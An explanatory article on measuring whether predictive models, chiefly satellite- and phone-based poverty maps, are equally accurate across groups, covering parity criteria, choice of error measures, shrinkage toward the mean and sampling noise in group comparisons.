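# Algorithmic equity as even accuracy across groups: definitions, measurement and reporting

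## What does it mean for a model's accuracy to be evenly distributed?

Algorithmic equity concerns how well automated predictions serve different groups of people. The term has several meanings. Under one of them, a predictive model is equitable if it is about as accurate for one group as for another. The groups may be demographic (women and men, ethnic groups, age bands), geographic (city and countryside) or economic (richer and poorer households). A model can be accurate on average and still be much less accurate for a small group, because a small group has little influence on the average.

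Aid programmes have begun to depend on such models. Governments need to know where poor people live, but censuses and household surveys, the usual sources, are slow and expensive. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, puts the cost of one annual round of the standard household survey in a single country at US$1.5 to 2 million. It also cites a 2015 World Bank assessment that found censuses and surveys inadequate for monitoring poverty in more than a third of low- and middle-income countries. Researchers therefore predict poverty from satellite images and phone records, and the resulting estimates for small areas form a poverty map.

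In the best-known case, Togo's government wanted to send cash to 60,000 of the country's poorest people during the COVID-19 pandemic but had no usable poverty data. It used satellite images to find the poorest districts and then phone records to pick out the poorest subscribers living there (Soman, Aiken and colleagues, 2022, *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*). Satellite-based poverty maps have also guided social assistance in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023, *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*). A wrong estimate can mean that a poor village gets no aid.

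### Making a poverty map

Many maps start from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme that has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. Its interviewers visit households in clusters, small groups of neighbouring households that correspond roughly to a village or an urban neighbourhood. Researchers compute a wealth index from the answers about possessions and housing. The index in *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) runs from 0, for a household with none of the listed assets, to 100, for a household with all of them, including a car and a flush toilet. Researchers then average the index over the households in each cluster. This average is the reference measure, against which they later check the predictions.

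The inputs must be available even for places without a survey. Pettersson and colleagues collected a series of daytime and night-time satellite images for about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, each image covering a square 6.72 km on a side. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) combines satellite data with phone records for 13,985 of Sri Lanka's smallest administrative divisions. The phone data include the number and length of calls, the distances callers travel and the type of handset, averaged or summed by phone tower.

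A model then learns to predict the reference measure from the inputs. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until its predictions for the surveyed places come close to the survey values. Aiken and colleagues used a simple linear method that minimises the average squared error. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, first trained a large neural network on three million pairs of satellite images without any wealth data, then tuned it on survey values. The images contain no direct record of wealth, but they show roads, building patterns, farmland and lights, which correlate with wealth.

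A model may fit the places in its training data and do badly elsewhere, so researchers hold some surveyed places back and test it on those. Aiken and colleagues randomly assigned 75% of places to training and 25% to testing, and repeated this 100 times. Pettersson and colleagues divided theirs into five parts, trained on three, used one to calibrate the model's margins of error and tested on the last, rotating the parts until each had been used for testing. The choice of held-out places affects the score, because neighbouring places resemble each other and a random draw leaves many test places beside training places. In Sri Lanka, the share of the poorest divisions that the model found was 4.1 percentage points higher with random splitting than when whole blocks of neighbouring divisions were held out.

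Once the model has passed its test, it produces estimates for everywhere else. Zheng and colleagues mapped the whole African continent in 6 km by 6 km squares for 2015 and 2025.

The test usually gives a single figure for all held-out places, the aggregate accuracy. For poverty maps this is often R², the share of the variation in the reference measure that the predictions explain. Pettersson and colleagues report 0.75, and they found values between 0.56 and 0.76 in eight recent papers. These are good results, but they leave a lot of error in individual places. In Pettersson and colleagues' model, a range that is right 90% of the time spans 28.7 points on the 100-point index for the median neighbourhood. An R² of 0.75 doesn't show whether those errors are spread evenly or concentrated in one kind of place.

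Accuracy here means agreement with the reference measure, which may itself be inaccurate. Algama and colleagues compared their census-based asset index with official estimates of consumption poverty. The index identified 17 of the 25 areas that were poorest by consumption. A model that reproduced the index perfectly would still have missed the other eight.

### Measuring accuracy group by group

Disaggregated evaluation means assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The definition comes from Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give it a mathematical form. Let m be a score for a single case, computed from the model's prediction and the true value,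 and let G be the group to which the case belongs. Performance is equal across groups when

E(m | G = g) = E(m) for every group g.

In words, the mean of m within each group equals the mean of m over everybody. If m is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is ordinary accuracy and the condition is accuracy parity. If m is the squared error, the condition requires equal mean squared error across groups. Parity therefore depends on the measure, and a model may have it on one measure but not another.

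For a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a household is below the poverty line, four counts are enough. True positives (TP) are poor households that the model classes as poor, and true negatives (TN) are households above the line that it classes as such. False positives (FP) are better-off households that it classes as poor; false negatives (FN) are poor households that it misses. Within any one group,

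accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

Soman and colleagues computed this for each major region of Togo. They matched 4,595 surveyed households to phone records, held out a quarter of the households for testing, and counted anyone living on less than US$1.90 a day as poor. They then took the lowest regional figure, which is the worst-group accuracy. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups or, when there are more than two, between the best-served and worst-served groups. Under exact parity, the gap is zero and the worst-group accuracy equals the aggregate accuracy.

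The link between the group figures and the aggregate is simple arithmetic. The number of correct predictions overall is the sum of the correct predictions in each group. Dividing by the total population gives

aggregate accuracy = w₁ × accuracy₁ + w₂ × accuracy₂ + …,

where each w is a group's share of the population under test. Aggregate accuracy is a population-weighted average, and so a group counts in it exactly as much as its numbers.

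Take an invented country where 80% of people live in cities. Model X is right for 95% of urban people and 70% of rural people. Model Y is right for 88% of both. In a population of 1,000 the results look like this:

| | Urban (800 people) | Rural (200 people) | Everyone (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% right, 40 errors | 70% right, 60 errors | 90% right, 100 errors |
| Model Y | 88% right, 96 errors | 88% right, 24 errors | 88% right, 120 errors |

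Model X does better in the last column, but it errs on 30% of rural people, compared with 12% for Model Y. Rural people make up a fifth of the population but bear three fifths of X's errors. The accuracy gap is 25 percentage points for X and zero for Y, and the worst-group accuracy is 70% for X and 88% for Y. Choosing Y over X would mean 36 fewer errors for rural people and 56 more for people in cities. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is an ethical question.

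The same identity limits how far a group's accuracy can fall below the aggregate. If the aggregate accuracy is 90% and a group makes up a fifth of the population, accuracy in that group could be as low as 50%, provided the model is right about everybody else. If the group makes up a tenth, its accuracy could be zero. Barocas and colleagues use this extreme case, in which a system is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in the other, and so scores 90%.

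Some common measures, such as R² and rank correlation, do not follow the weighted-average rule. They are calculated over a whole set of places and have no value for a single place, so the national figure is not an average of the urban and rural figures and can be higher than both.

### Accuracy parity among other criteria

Equal accuracy is one of many conditions that researchers have proposed for comparing groups. *Classification*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, refers to dozens and sorts them into three families by what they equalise. For a model that flags people as poor, the main conditions can be stated with this notation: Ŷ = 1 for a person the model flags, Y = 1 for a person who is poor by the reference measure, and P for a probability.

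- Accuracy parity: the model is right equally often in every group. P(Ŷ = Y | G = g) is the same for all g.
- Demographic parity: the model flags the same share of every group, whatever the group's real poverty rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) is the same for all g.
- Equalised odds: poor people have the same chance of a flag in every group, and so do people who are not poor. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) is the same for all g, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
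- Predictive parity: a flagged person is equally likely to be poor in every group. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = g) is the same for all g.
- Calibration within groups: where the model gives a probability R in place of a yes or no, that probability is correct in every group. P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for all g and r.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes demographic parity and equal opportunity as the most popular criteria. Equal opportunity is the half of equalised odds that concerns people with Y = 1. The paper measures a violation of either criterion as the absolute difference between two groups, much like an accuracy gap.

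Accuracy parity does not belong to any of the textbook's three families, and it guarantees none of the other conditions on the list. The reason is that accuracy mixes two kinds of success in proportions that depend on how common poverty is. If p is the poverty rate in a group, then

accuracy = p × (share of the poor flagged) + (1 − p) × (share of the non-poor left unflagged).

Suppose that in the invented country 10% of urban people and 50% of rural people are poor. Model Y, which is 88% accurate in both places, might correctly flag 32 of the 80 urban poor and wrongly flag 48 other people. In the countryside it might correctly flag 88 of the 100 poor and wrongly flag 12 other people. Accuracy is equal, but a poor person has a 40% chance of being flagged in the city and an 88% chance in the countryside, so equalised odds fails. Predictive parity also fails, because 40% of flagged people are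 actually poor in the city and 88% in the countryside. The model flags 10% of urban people and 50% of rural people, which violates demographic parity even though those are the true poverty rates.

### Other meanings of equity

Outside this technical setting, "equity" often means giving more to those who have less. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, examined 202 papers, mostly from research on human-computer interaction, and found that only 27% defined the word. Some of the definitions are based on need, as when a food charity sends donations to the recipients who need them most. Others are based on contribution, so that people are rewarded according to the work they do. Still others equate equity with equality, such as equal statistics across groups, and even accuracy is a definition of this kind.

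A model can be equally accurate across groups without its use being equitable. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) argues that strict equality across groups is inadequate for promoting health equity with clinical prediction models. It looks instead at how using a model affects patients' health and how to share out limited resources. In aid, a poverty map with equal accuracy everywhere could serve a programme that favours the poorest or one that favours the ruling party's districts. From here on, "equity" means only even accuracy across groups.

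### Where group-by-group testing came from

Reporting results by group predates machine learning researchers' interest in the practice. Barocas and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires clinical trial results to be reported by race, gender and age, and to face recognition studies from the early 2000s that compared demographic groups. Still, the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes attention to demographic criteria in statistics and machine learning as relatively new.

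*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the practice widely known by auditing commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the existing test sets were part of the problem, since lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size, so a program that erred on 30% of darker-skinned faces and 1% of lighter-skinned ones would still score 95% on the second set. They therefore built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, with a dermatologist providing the final skin-type labels. They tested three commercial products on four groups, crossing gender with skin type. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

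Earlier tests had already found lower accuracy for women and for Black people. By combining the two attributes, Gender Shades isolated results for a group that neither comparison alone would have singled out. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the audit had led the three companies to address the disparities, and in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran its own evaluation of face recognition by race, sex, age and country of birth. Their 2021 paper sets out the choices that anyone designing such a test has to make.

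Poverty mapping took up the idea at about the same time. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on unfamiliar data, includes a poverty-mapping task covering urban and rural places in 23 countries. It reports an average score and a worst-group measure, which is the lower of the urban and rural correlations between predicted and actual wealth. The practice spread slowly. In 2023 Aiken and colleagues wrote that there was still no systematic study of fairness in satellite-based poverty maps, and they tested maps of ten countries to provide one.

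## Which measure of accuracy should be compared?

The choice of measure often determines whether a poverty map looks equally accurate in cities and in the countryside. Some measures count wrong decisions about who is poor. Others show how far estimates are from the true values, or whether places are ranked correctly.

### Right and wrong decisions

Share correct is the ordinary accuracy defined in the previous section. It counts missing a poor household and wrongly flagging a better-off one as equally serious errors. Where few people are poor, most of a model's score can come from not flagging better-off households.

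Two other rates look at the errors separately. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, used both to evaluate Togo's cash programme. With the same four counts as before (TP, TN, FP and FN), they are

exclusion error = FN / (TP + FN)

inclusion error = FP / (TP + FP).

Exclusion error is the share of poor people whom the model misses. Inclusion error is the share of the people it selects who are not poor. Researchers often instead report recall, which is one minus exclusion error, and precision, which is one minus inclusion error.

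Two groups can have the same share correct but very different exclusion errors. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 100 people are poor and the model classifies nobody as poor. In group B, 500 people are poor, and the model misses 50 of them and wrongly classifies 50 of the other 500 as poor. The share correct is 90% in both groups, but the exclusion error is 100% in group A and 10% in group B.

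| | Poor people | Poor people missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share correct | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Group B | 500 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 10% |

By share correct there is no gap at all, and by exclusion error the gap is 90 percentage points. (Inclusion error has no value in group A, because the model selects nobody there.)

Real programmes show the same weakness in milder form. The rural phase of Togo's programme had money for 29% of the people who registered. Picking 29% at random would have classified about 59% correctly (0.29² + 0.71² ≈ 0.59) but reached only about 30% of the poorest. The phone-based model in the study by Aiken and colleagues classified 69% correctly and reached 47% of the poorest. A reader who saw only the 69% might not realise that the model missed more than half of the poorest.

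Exclusion error should be reported with inclusion error, because a model that flags everybody has an exclusion error of zero. It is also calculated only from a group's poor members, who may be few or absent. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues trained their models to recognise 1,925 divisions that fell below a cut-off on the asset index, all of them rural. Exclusion error at that cut-off is therefore undefined for Sri Lanka's towns, which may still have poverty that this index and cut-off don't capture.

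A further measure shows whether a group gets more or less than its share of selections. Soman and colleagues subtract the true share of poor people in a region from the share that the model calls poor, which works out as

over-selection = (FP − FN) / N,

with N the number of people in the region. They call it demographic parity, although it differs from the criterion of that name in the previous section, which ignores true poverty rates. A positive value means that the model selects too many people in the region. Errors of the two kinds cancel, however. A region where the model misses 50 poor people and wrongly flags 50 others scores zero, and so does one where it misses 250 and wrongly flags 250.

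### Selecting a fixed number

Many programmes select the poorest k people or places, where k is the number their budget covers, instead of using a poverty line. Recall at a fixed quota suits these programmes. It is the share of the truly poorest k that the model also ranks among the poorest k.

Precision and recall are then equal, because recall divides the number of correctly selected places by the number sought, precision divides it by the number selected, and both of those numbers are k. Each place that the model wrongly selects takes the slot of one that it should have selected, so FP equals FN. Other summaries of the overlap add no information either. Algama and colleagues also give the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap by the number of places in either set, but it equals R / (2 − R), where R is recall. Their asset index found 17 of the 25 poorest areas and missed eight, which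 gives a recall of 68% and a Jaccard index of 52%.

Share correct also follows from recall in this setting. If the quota is a fraction q of the population, then

share correct = 1 − 2q(1 − R).

With q = 0.29 and R = 0.47, this gives Togo's 69% accuracy. With a quota of 10%, a model that finds no one in the target group still classifies 80% of people correctly.

Precision and recall are no longer equal when the target is everyone below a poverty line. In the phone survey that Aiken and colleagues used for rural Togo, 76% of people had an estimated consumption below US$1.90 a day. A programme that can pay only 29% of people cannot reach more than 38% of that group, even if its ranking and precision are perfect. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, gives an example of ten people with incomes from $6 to $100, four of them below the $20 poverty line. If a programme pays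 the third and fourth poorest, the book puts exclusion error against the poverty line at 50% and inclusion error at zero. If the aim was to reach the poorest 20%, meaning the two poorest people, both errors are 100%.

Recall also rises with the quota, so recall figures for two groups are comparable only at the same quota. A random choice of k places out of N finds, on average, a fraction k/N of the poorest k. *Targeting the Poorest*, a study by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), shows the effect of the quota on proxy means tests, which estimate a household's consumption from easily observed facts such as its housing. In Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka, the errors ran from 44% to 55% when the programme covered a fifth of the population, and from 57% to 71% when it covered a tenth. Algama and colleagues tested a model in the Northern Province, which they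 had left out of its training data. Recall was 46% at a quota of a quarter and 97% at three quarters, compared with the 25% and 75% expected by chance.

There are two ways to compute recall for a group such as urban places. The first keeps the national quota and measures the share of urban places in the country's poorest fifth that the model selects. This version matters for a national programme. The second has the model select only among urban places and measures the share of the poorest fifth of urban places that it finds. This version fits a programme confined to cities, and Aiken and colleagues used it in their ten-country study. Precision equals recall in the second version. Under a national quota the two can differ, since the model may select more rural places than belong in the poorest fifth and correspondingly fewer urban ones.

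All of these counts give a small village the same weight as a crowded neighbourhood, so recall does not show how many poor people the money reaches. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) addresses this in Nigeria by computing the share of transfers that would go to poor people if a programme selected whole administrative areas. A programme that uses an area-level map can have high recall and still pay many better-off residents of poor areas.

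### Errors in the estimated value

Poverty maps usually give each place a score that one can compare directly with the reference measure. Mean squared error is the average of (ŷ − y)² over the places in a group, where ŷ is the prediction and y the reference value. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 2 points counts as much as four errors of 1 point. Soman and colleagues computed both mean squared error and share correct for each region of Togo, and took the highest regional mean squared error as the figure for the worst-served region.

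The scale on which wealth is measured can create or remove a gap in squared error between rich and poor groups. Suppose a model predicts $1.50 a day for a household that lives on $1, and $15 for one that lives on $10. In dollars, the squared error is 0.25 for the poorer household and 25 for the richer. In logarithms, the two errors are identical because both predictions are 50% too high. Neither scale is wrong. Aiken and colleagues took logarithms for the United States and India, where they used income and consumption, and left the asset indices of the other eight countries as they were.

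Signed error is the average of ŷ − y, so it keeps the direction. A positive value means that the model makes the group look richer than it is. The two measures are connected:

mean squared error = (signed error)² + variance of the errors.

If every prediction in one group is 0.5 too high, while in another group half are 0.5 too high and half are 0.5 too low, both groups have a mean squared error of 0.25. The mean signed error is 0.5 in the first group and zero in the second, and only the first would look systematically too rich to an aid programme. Mean signed error can also mislead, because it can be zero for a group even when the predictions for every place in it are very inaccurate.

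R² turns squared error into a relative measure by dividing it by the variance of the true values:

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of y.

The denominator causes trouble when groups are compared. Variance over a whole country has two parts, the variance within groups and the variance between their averages. For groups with population shares w, means μ and variances σ²,

total variance = Σ w σ² + Σ w (μ − overall mean)².

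In a hypothetical country with equal numbers of urban and rural places, mean wealth is +0.7 in urban places and −0.7 in rural ones. Within each group, the variance is 0.5 and the mean squared error of the predictions is 0.3. The variance between groups is 0.7² = 0.49, so total variance is 0.99 and national R² is 1 − 0.3/0.99, or about 0.70. R² within each group excludes the between-group variance, so it is only 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.40. National R² is therefore much higher than R² in either group, even though the mean squared error is the same everywhere.

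For example, a very crude model that used only whether a place was urban or rural, and predicted +0.7 or −0.7 accordingly, would have a squared error of 0.5. Its R² would be 0.49 nationally and exactly zero within each group. A model can therefore have a good national R² and give no information about who is poor within a city.

Because R² divides the mean squared error by the variance of a group's true values, it can differ between two groups that have equal errors. With a mean squared error of 0.2 in each, a group whose true values have a variance of 0.8 gets an R² of 0.75, and a more homogeneous group with a variance of 0.4 gets 0.50. The lower score is appropriate for some purposes, because similar places are harder to tell apart and errors of a given size matter more there. But it does not mean that the second group has larger errors.

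Some researchers compute R² as the square of the correlation between predictions and reference values. This version agrees with the R² defined above for a well-fitted model over its whole test population, but the two can differ greatly within a group. Suppose we add 0.5 to every prediction in the invented countryside, where errors average zero. The squared correlation does not change, but squared error rises from 0.30 to 0.55 and the R² defined above drops from 0.40 to −0.10, meaning the predictions are worse than giving every rural place the rural average. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* warns that R² and correlation do not detect systematic over- or underestimation. That is true of squared correlation but not of the R² defined above, so a paper that compares R² across groups needs to state which formula it used.

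*Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, by Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez, raises a second difficulty. Survey estimates for small areas are noisy, so a map's measured errors include the survey's own. To avoid this problem, the researchers treated a very large Mexican survey from 2015 as if it were a census. They drew 500 samples from it, made poverty maps from the samples and compared these with the full survey's poverty rates. This let them measure bias and squared error against something close to the truth, which ordinary evaluations can't do. If survey noise adds 0.1 to the variance of the reference values in one of the invented groups, that group's measured squared error rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and its R² falls from 0.40 to 0.33, even though the model predicts actual wealth just as well as before. Survey noise alone can therefore make a model look less accurate for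 groups with smaller or lower-quality survey samples.

### Errors in the order

Selecting the poorest places requires only the right order. Rank correlation compares the two orderings. If N places have true ranks r and predicted ranks r̂, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (r − r̂)² / (N(N² − 1)).

Rank correlation is 1 when the predicted and true orderings are identical, and about zero when the predicted ordering is random. Adding a constant to every prediction, or halving them all, doesn't change it, so it is a poor measure of how accurate a map's estimated values are.

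Rank correlation also doesn't distinguish errors that matter to a programme from errors that don't. Suppose a programme can fund two of ten places, and a model swaps the second and third poorest. Rank correlation is 0.988, but recall at the quota is only 50%. If the model swaps the two richest instead, rank correlation is still 0.988, but recall is 100%. Like R², rank correlation tends to fall when a group's true values lie close together. Algama and colleagues suggest that a narrow range of wealth in Sri Lanka's towns may partly explain the lower correlation there.

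Aiken and colleagues' Togo study also reports the area under the curve, which summarises how well a method selects the poorest across all possible quotas. Random selection scores 0.5 and perfect selection scores 1. The measure does not depend on one budget, but it gives weight to quotas no programme would use.

Error in rank shows whether a model ranks a group too high or too low in wealth, which rank correlation does not. It is the average of predicted rank minus true rank for the places in a group, with the poorest place ranked first, so a positive value means the group is ranked too high. Over the whole population it must be zero, because a place can move up only if others move down. If 80% of places are rural and the model ranks them two positions too high on average, it must rank the urban ones eight positions too low on average. Algama and colleagues note that the mean difference in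 rank was zero by construction when they compared the asset index with official poverty estimates. The mean absolute difference, which ignores direction, was 12.8 percentile points among the poorest and richest areas and 28.2 among those in the middle.

Average rank error can hide wide variation within a group. Aiken and colleagues therefore plotted the whole distribution of rank differences for women, men and each ethnic group in Togo.

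Signed error and error in rank may lead to different conclusions. If a model predicts that every place's wealth is half as far from the national average as it really is, it overestimates the poorer group and underestimates the richer one but still ranks every place correctly. In the ten-country study, signed error had the same direction in every country, but error in rank did not. Random error also makes error in rank harder to interpret, because noise alone tends to move poor places up the ranking and rich ones down. Aiken and colleagues therefore added random noise to true wealth, matched to the size of the model's errors, and used the resulting rank errors as a baseline. Only a difference from that baseline suggests a pattern particular to satellite predictions.

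### Shrinkage toward the mean

Signed error by wealth level needs separate treatment, because even the best possible model will make the poor look richer than they are. When an image is ambiguous, a model that minimises squared error predicts a value closer to the average, because an extreme prediction tends to produce a larger squared error if wrong. The predictions therefore vary less than true wealth.

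The size of the effect has a simple formula when the data are jointly normal, meaning that true and predicted wealth follow bell curves and are linearly related. We measure wealth y in standard deviations from the mean, so that its variance is 1, and write y = ŷ + e, where ŷ is predicted wealth and e is the prediction error.

1. In a best-fitting model, e is uncorrelated with ŷ. If it were correlated, the model could use ŷ to predict part of e and improve.
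2. The variances therefore add up: 1 = Var(ŷ) + Var(e). Since R² = 1 − Var(e), the variance of the predictions is R².
3. The covariance of ŷ with y equals its covariance with ŷ + e, which is just Var(ŷ), or R² again.
4. The average prediction at a given true wealth lies on a straight line whose slope is that covariance divided by the variance of y, which is 1.

The result is

E(ŷ | y) = R² × y.

With an R² of 0.6, places whose true value is one standard deviation below the mean get an average prediction of −0.6. The poorest fifth of a normal distribution has an average of about −1.40, so its average prediction is −0.84, an overestimate of 0.56 standard deviations. The model underestimates the richest fifth by the same amount. The error for the poorest fifth would be 0.28 at an R² of 0.8 and 0.84 at an R² of 0.4.

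The map is still calibrated in the ordinary sense, since places to which the model gives −0.84 have an average true wealth of −0.84. Errors average out among places with the same prediction but not among places with the same true wealth, and the latter comparison is the one that shows how a model treats the poor.

Real models come close to the formula. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) reports an average slope of 0.79 for African wealth maps, with an R² between 0.74 and 0.76. *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping* (Ru, Tennant and colleagues, 2026) also reports errors in the familiar direction, with overestimates in poor and rural parts of East Africa and underestimates in wealthier and urban ones.

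The harm from shrinkage depends on how the predictions are used. Pulling every place toward the same average by the same proportion does not change their ranking, but it can change how many fall below a poverty line. If the line is set so that 20% of places are truly below it and R² is 0.6, the predictions put only about 14% below it.

It also biases estimates of a programme's effect. Pettersson and colleagues write the prediction as ŷ = k y + m + e, where y is true wealth, k is the slope, m is a constant and e is random noise. Suppose a lottery decides which villages receive a programme, and researchers then compare average predicted wealth in the two sets of villages. The constant m cancels out, and the noise averages out if it is unrelated to the programme, so the estimated effect is k times the true effect. With a slope of 0.79, a programme that raised wealth by 5 points on the index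 would appear to have raised it by about 4. If k were 0.8 in the cities and 0.5 in the countryside, the same 5-point gain would appear as 4 points in the cities and 2.5 in the countryside, and a government might conclude that the programme worked better in cities.

### One map under all the measures

The invented country from the R² example illustrates all of this. Assume that wealth within each group follows a bell curve and that the model makes the best prediction it can for each group. A programme selects the fifth of places that the model ranks poorest nationwide. This selection includes 65% of the places that are truly in the poorest fifth. The measures give the following results for this one set of predictions.

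| Measure | Urban places | Rural places |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Signed error | 0 | 0 |
| R² within the group | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation within the group | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Recall, poorest fifth of each group | 52% | 52% |
| Error in rank, in percentile points | +3.4 | −3.4 |
| Share correct, poorest fifth nationwide | 99% | 73% |
| Exclusion error, poorest fifth nationwide | 98% | 33% |

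Five measures are exactly equal for cities and the countryside. The model appears to serve the countryside much worse when judged by the share of its predictions that are correct. Exclusion error is 65 percentage points higher in cities, because the model misses nearly every poor urban place.

This happens because predictions shrink toward each group's own average. For places with a true wealth of −1.0, the average prediction is −0.82 if the place is rural and +0.02 if it is urban, so the urban place looks typical and gets nothing. Underestimates for rich urban places cancel these overestimates in the urban signed error. The overestimates also barely change the share correct, because only about 12 in every 1,000 urban places belong to the national poorest fifth.

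This doesn't make exclusion error the right measure in general. The 98% concerns very few places, and this map would be adequate for a statistics office that wanted average urban and rural wealth. The choice of measure has to depend on how the predictions will be used, and it is best made before anyone sees the results, because with eight measures available it is easy to find one that shows parity.

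| Use of the model | Measures worth comparing across groups | Measures that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking areas to select a fixed number | Recall at the programme's actual quota; error in rank, for the direction; the share of transfers that reach poor people, if areas differ in size | National rank correlation, which mixes differences between groups with differences within them; signed error, which can be large when the order is right |
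| Applying a poverty line | Exclusion error and inclusion error together; over-selection | Share correct, if poverty rates differ between groups |
| Estimating a group's average wealth or poverty rate | Signed error; mean squared error of the area estimates | Rank correlation and squared correlation, which ignore systematic over- or underestimation |
| Measuring a programme's effect | The slope of predictions on true values in each group | Signed error, because a constant error cancels out; R², which can be high while the estimated effect is too small |

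## How can a real gap be told from sampling noise?

Researchers measure a group's accuracy on a limited number of test cases, and a different sample would give a different figure. Two groups that a model serves equally well will therefore rarely have the same measured accuracy. Chance alone can produce a large gap when the groups are small or when there are many of them.

### The standard error of a group's accuracy

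Suppose a model is right with probability p for each member of a group, and the test set contains n independent members. Measured accuracy then varies around p from sample to sample. The standard deviation of this variation, called the standard error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With a true accuracy of 80% and 25 test cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, here between 64% and 96%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

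The difference in accuracy between two groups is noisier than either group's accuracy alone, with a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For two groups of 25, this is about 11 points, so even an observed difference of 20 points is compatible with equal true accuracy.

The gap between the best-served and worst-served of many groups is even more misleading, because it compares the luckiest sample with the unluckiest. The highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a bell curve are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of ten groups of 25. Each group's measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 8 points, so the expected gap is about 3.08 × 8 ≈ 25 points, and the worst group would score about 67% on average. The table gives the expected gap, in percentage points, when every group has a true accuracy of 80%.

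| Test cases per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | 19 | 25 | 30 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 400 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Soman and colleagues had about 1,150 test households in Togo. If five regions supplied equal shares, each would have had about 230. At 70% accuracy, each region's standard error would be 3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst regions.

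For exclusion error, n is only the number of poor people in the group. An audit in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared how often a hospital model identified patients in different racial groups who later returned to hospital. Two of the groups had only 43 and 31 such cases.

R² and rank correlation have no equally simple formula for their uncertainty, so researchers usually estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw places at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, then recompute the measure. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

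### How many cases are enough?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. A common target is 80% power, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The number of cases needed in each of two equal groups is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a gap between 80% and 75% accuracy with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, requires 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,100 cases per group. Detecting a gap between 80% and 77.5% requires about 4,200 per group. With only 25 cases per group, the chance of detecting the 5-point gap is about 7%, and the gap would have to exceed 35 points for the test to reach 80% power.

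Having many test cases from the majority group does not make up for having too few from the minority group. Even with unlimited cases from a group with 80% accuracy, the test set would need about 590 from a group with 75% accuracy to distinguish the gap from sampling noise.

Audits often use much smaller samples than these. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit of models that predict patients' risks, divided its test data into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. With two groups of 308, an audit would detect a real difference between 80% and 75% accuracy only about a third of the time.

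### Why summaries overstate disparity

With many groups, researchers often reduce the results to one number, such as the largest gap, the average distance from the mean or the variance between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that these summaries are too high on average, even though each group's accuracy figure is unbiased. If all groups are truly equal, the correct value is zero, and because the summaries can't be negative, sampling error can only push the estimate up.

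For the variance, the size of the overstatement is known exactly. With K groups and a standard error of σₖ for group k,

expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ².

The last term is the average sampling variance, and the correction is to subtract an estimate of it:

corrected variance = max(0, observed variance − (1/K) Σ σ̂ₖ²).

For accuracy, σ̂ₖ² is the group's measured accuracy times one minus that accuracy, divided by the number of cases in the group. A variance can't be negative, so the formula uses zero when the subtraction gives a negative number. Statisticians have used the same estimator since the 1950s, notably to measure how much results vary between medical studies.

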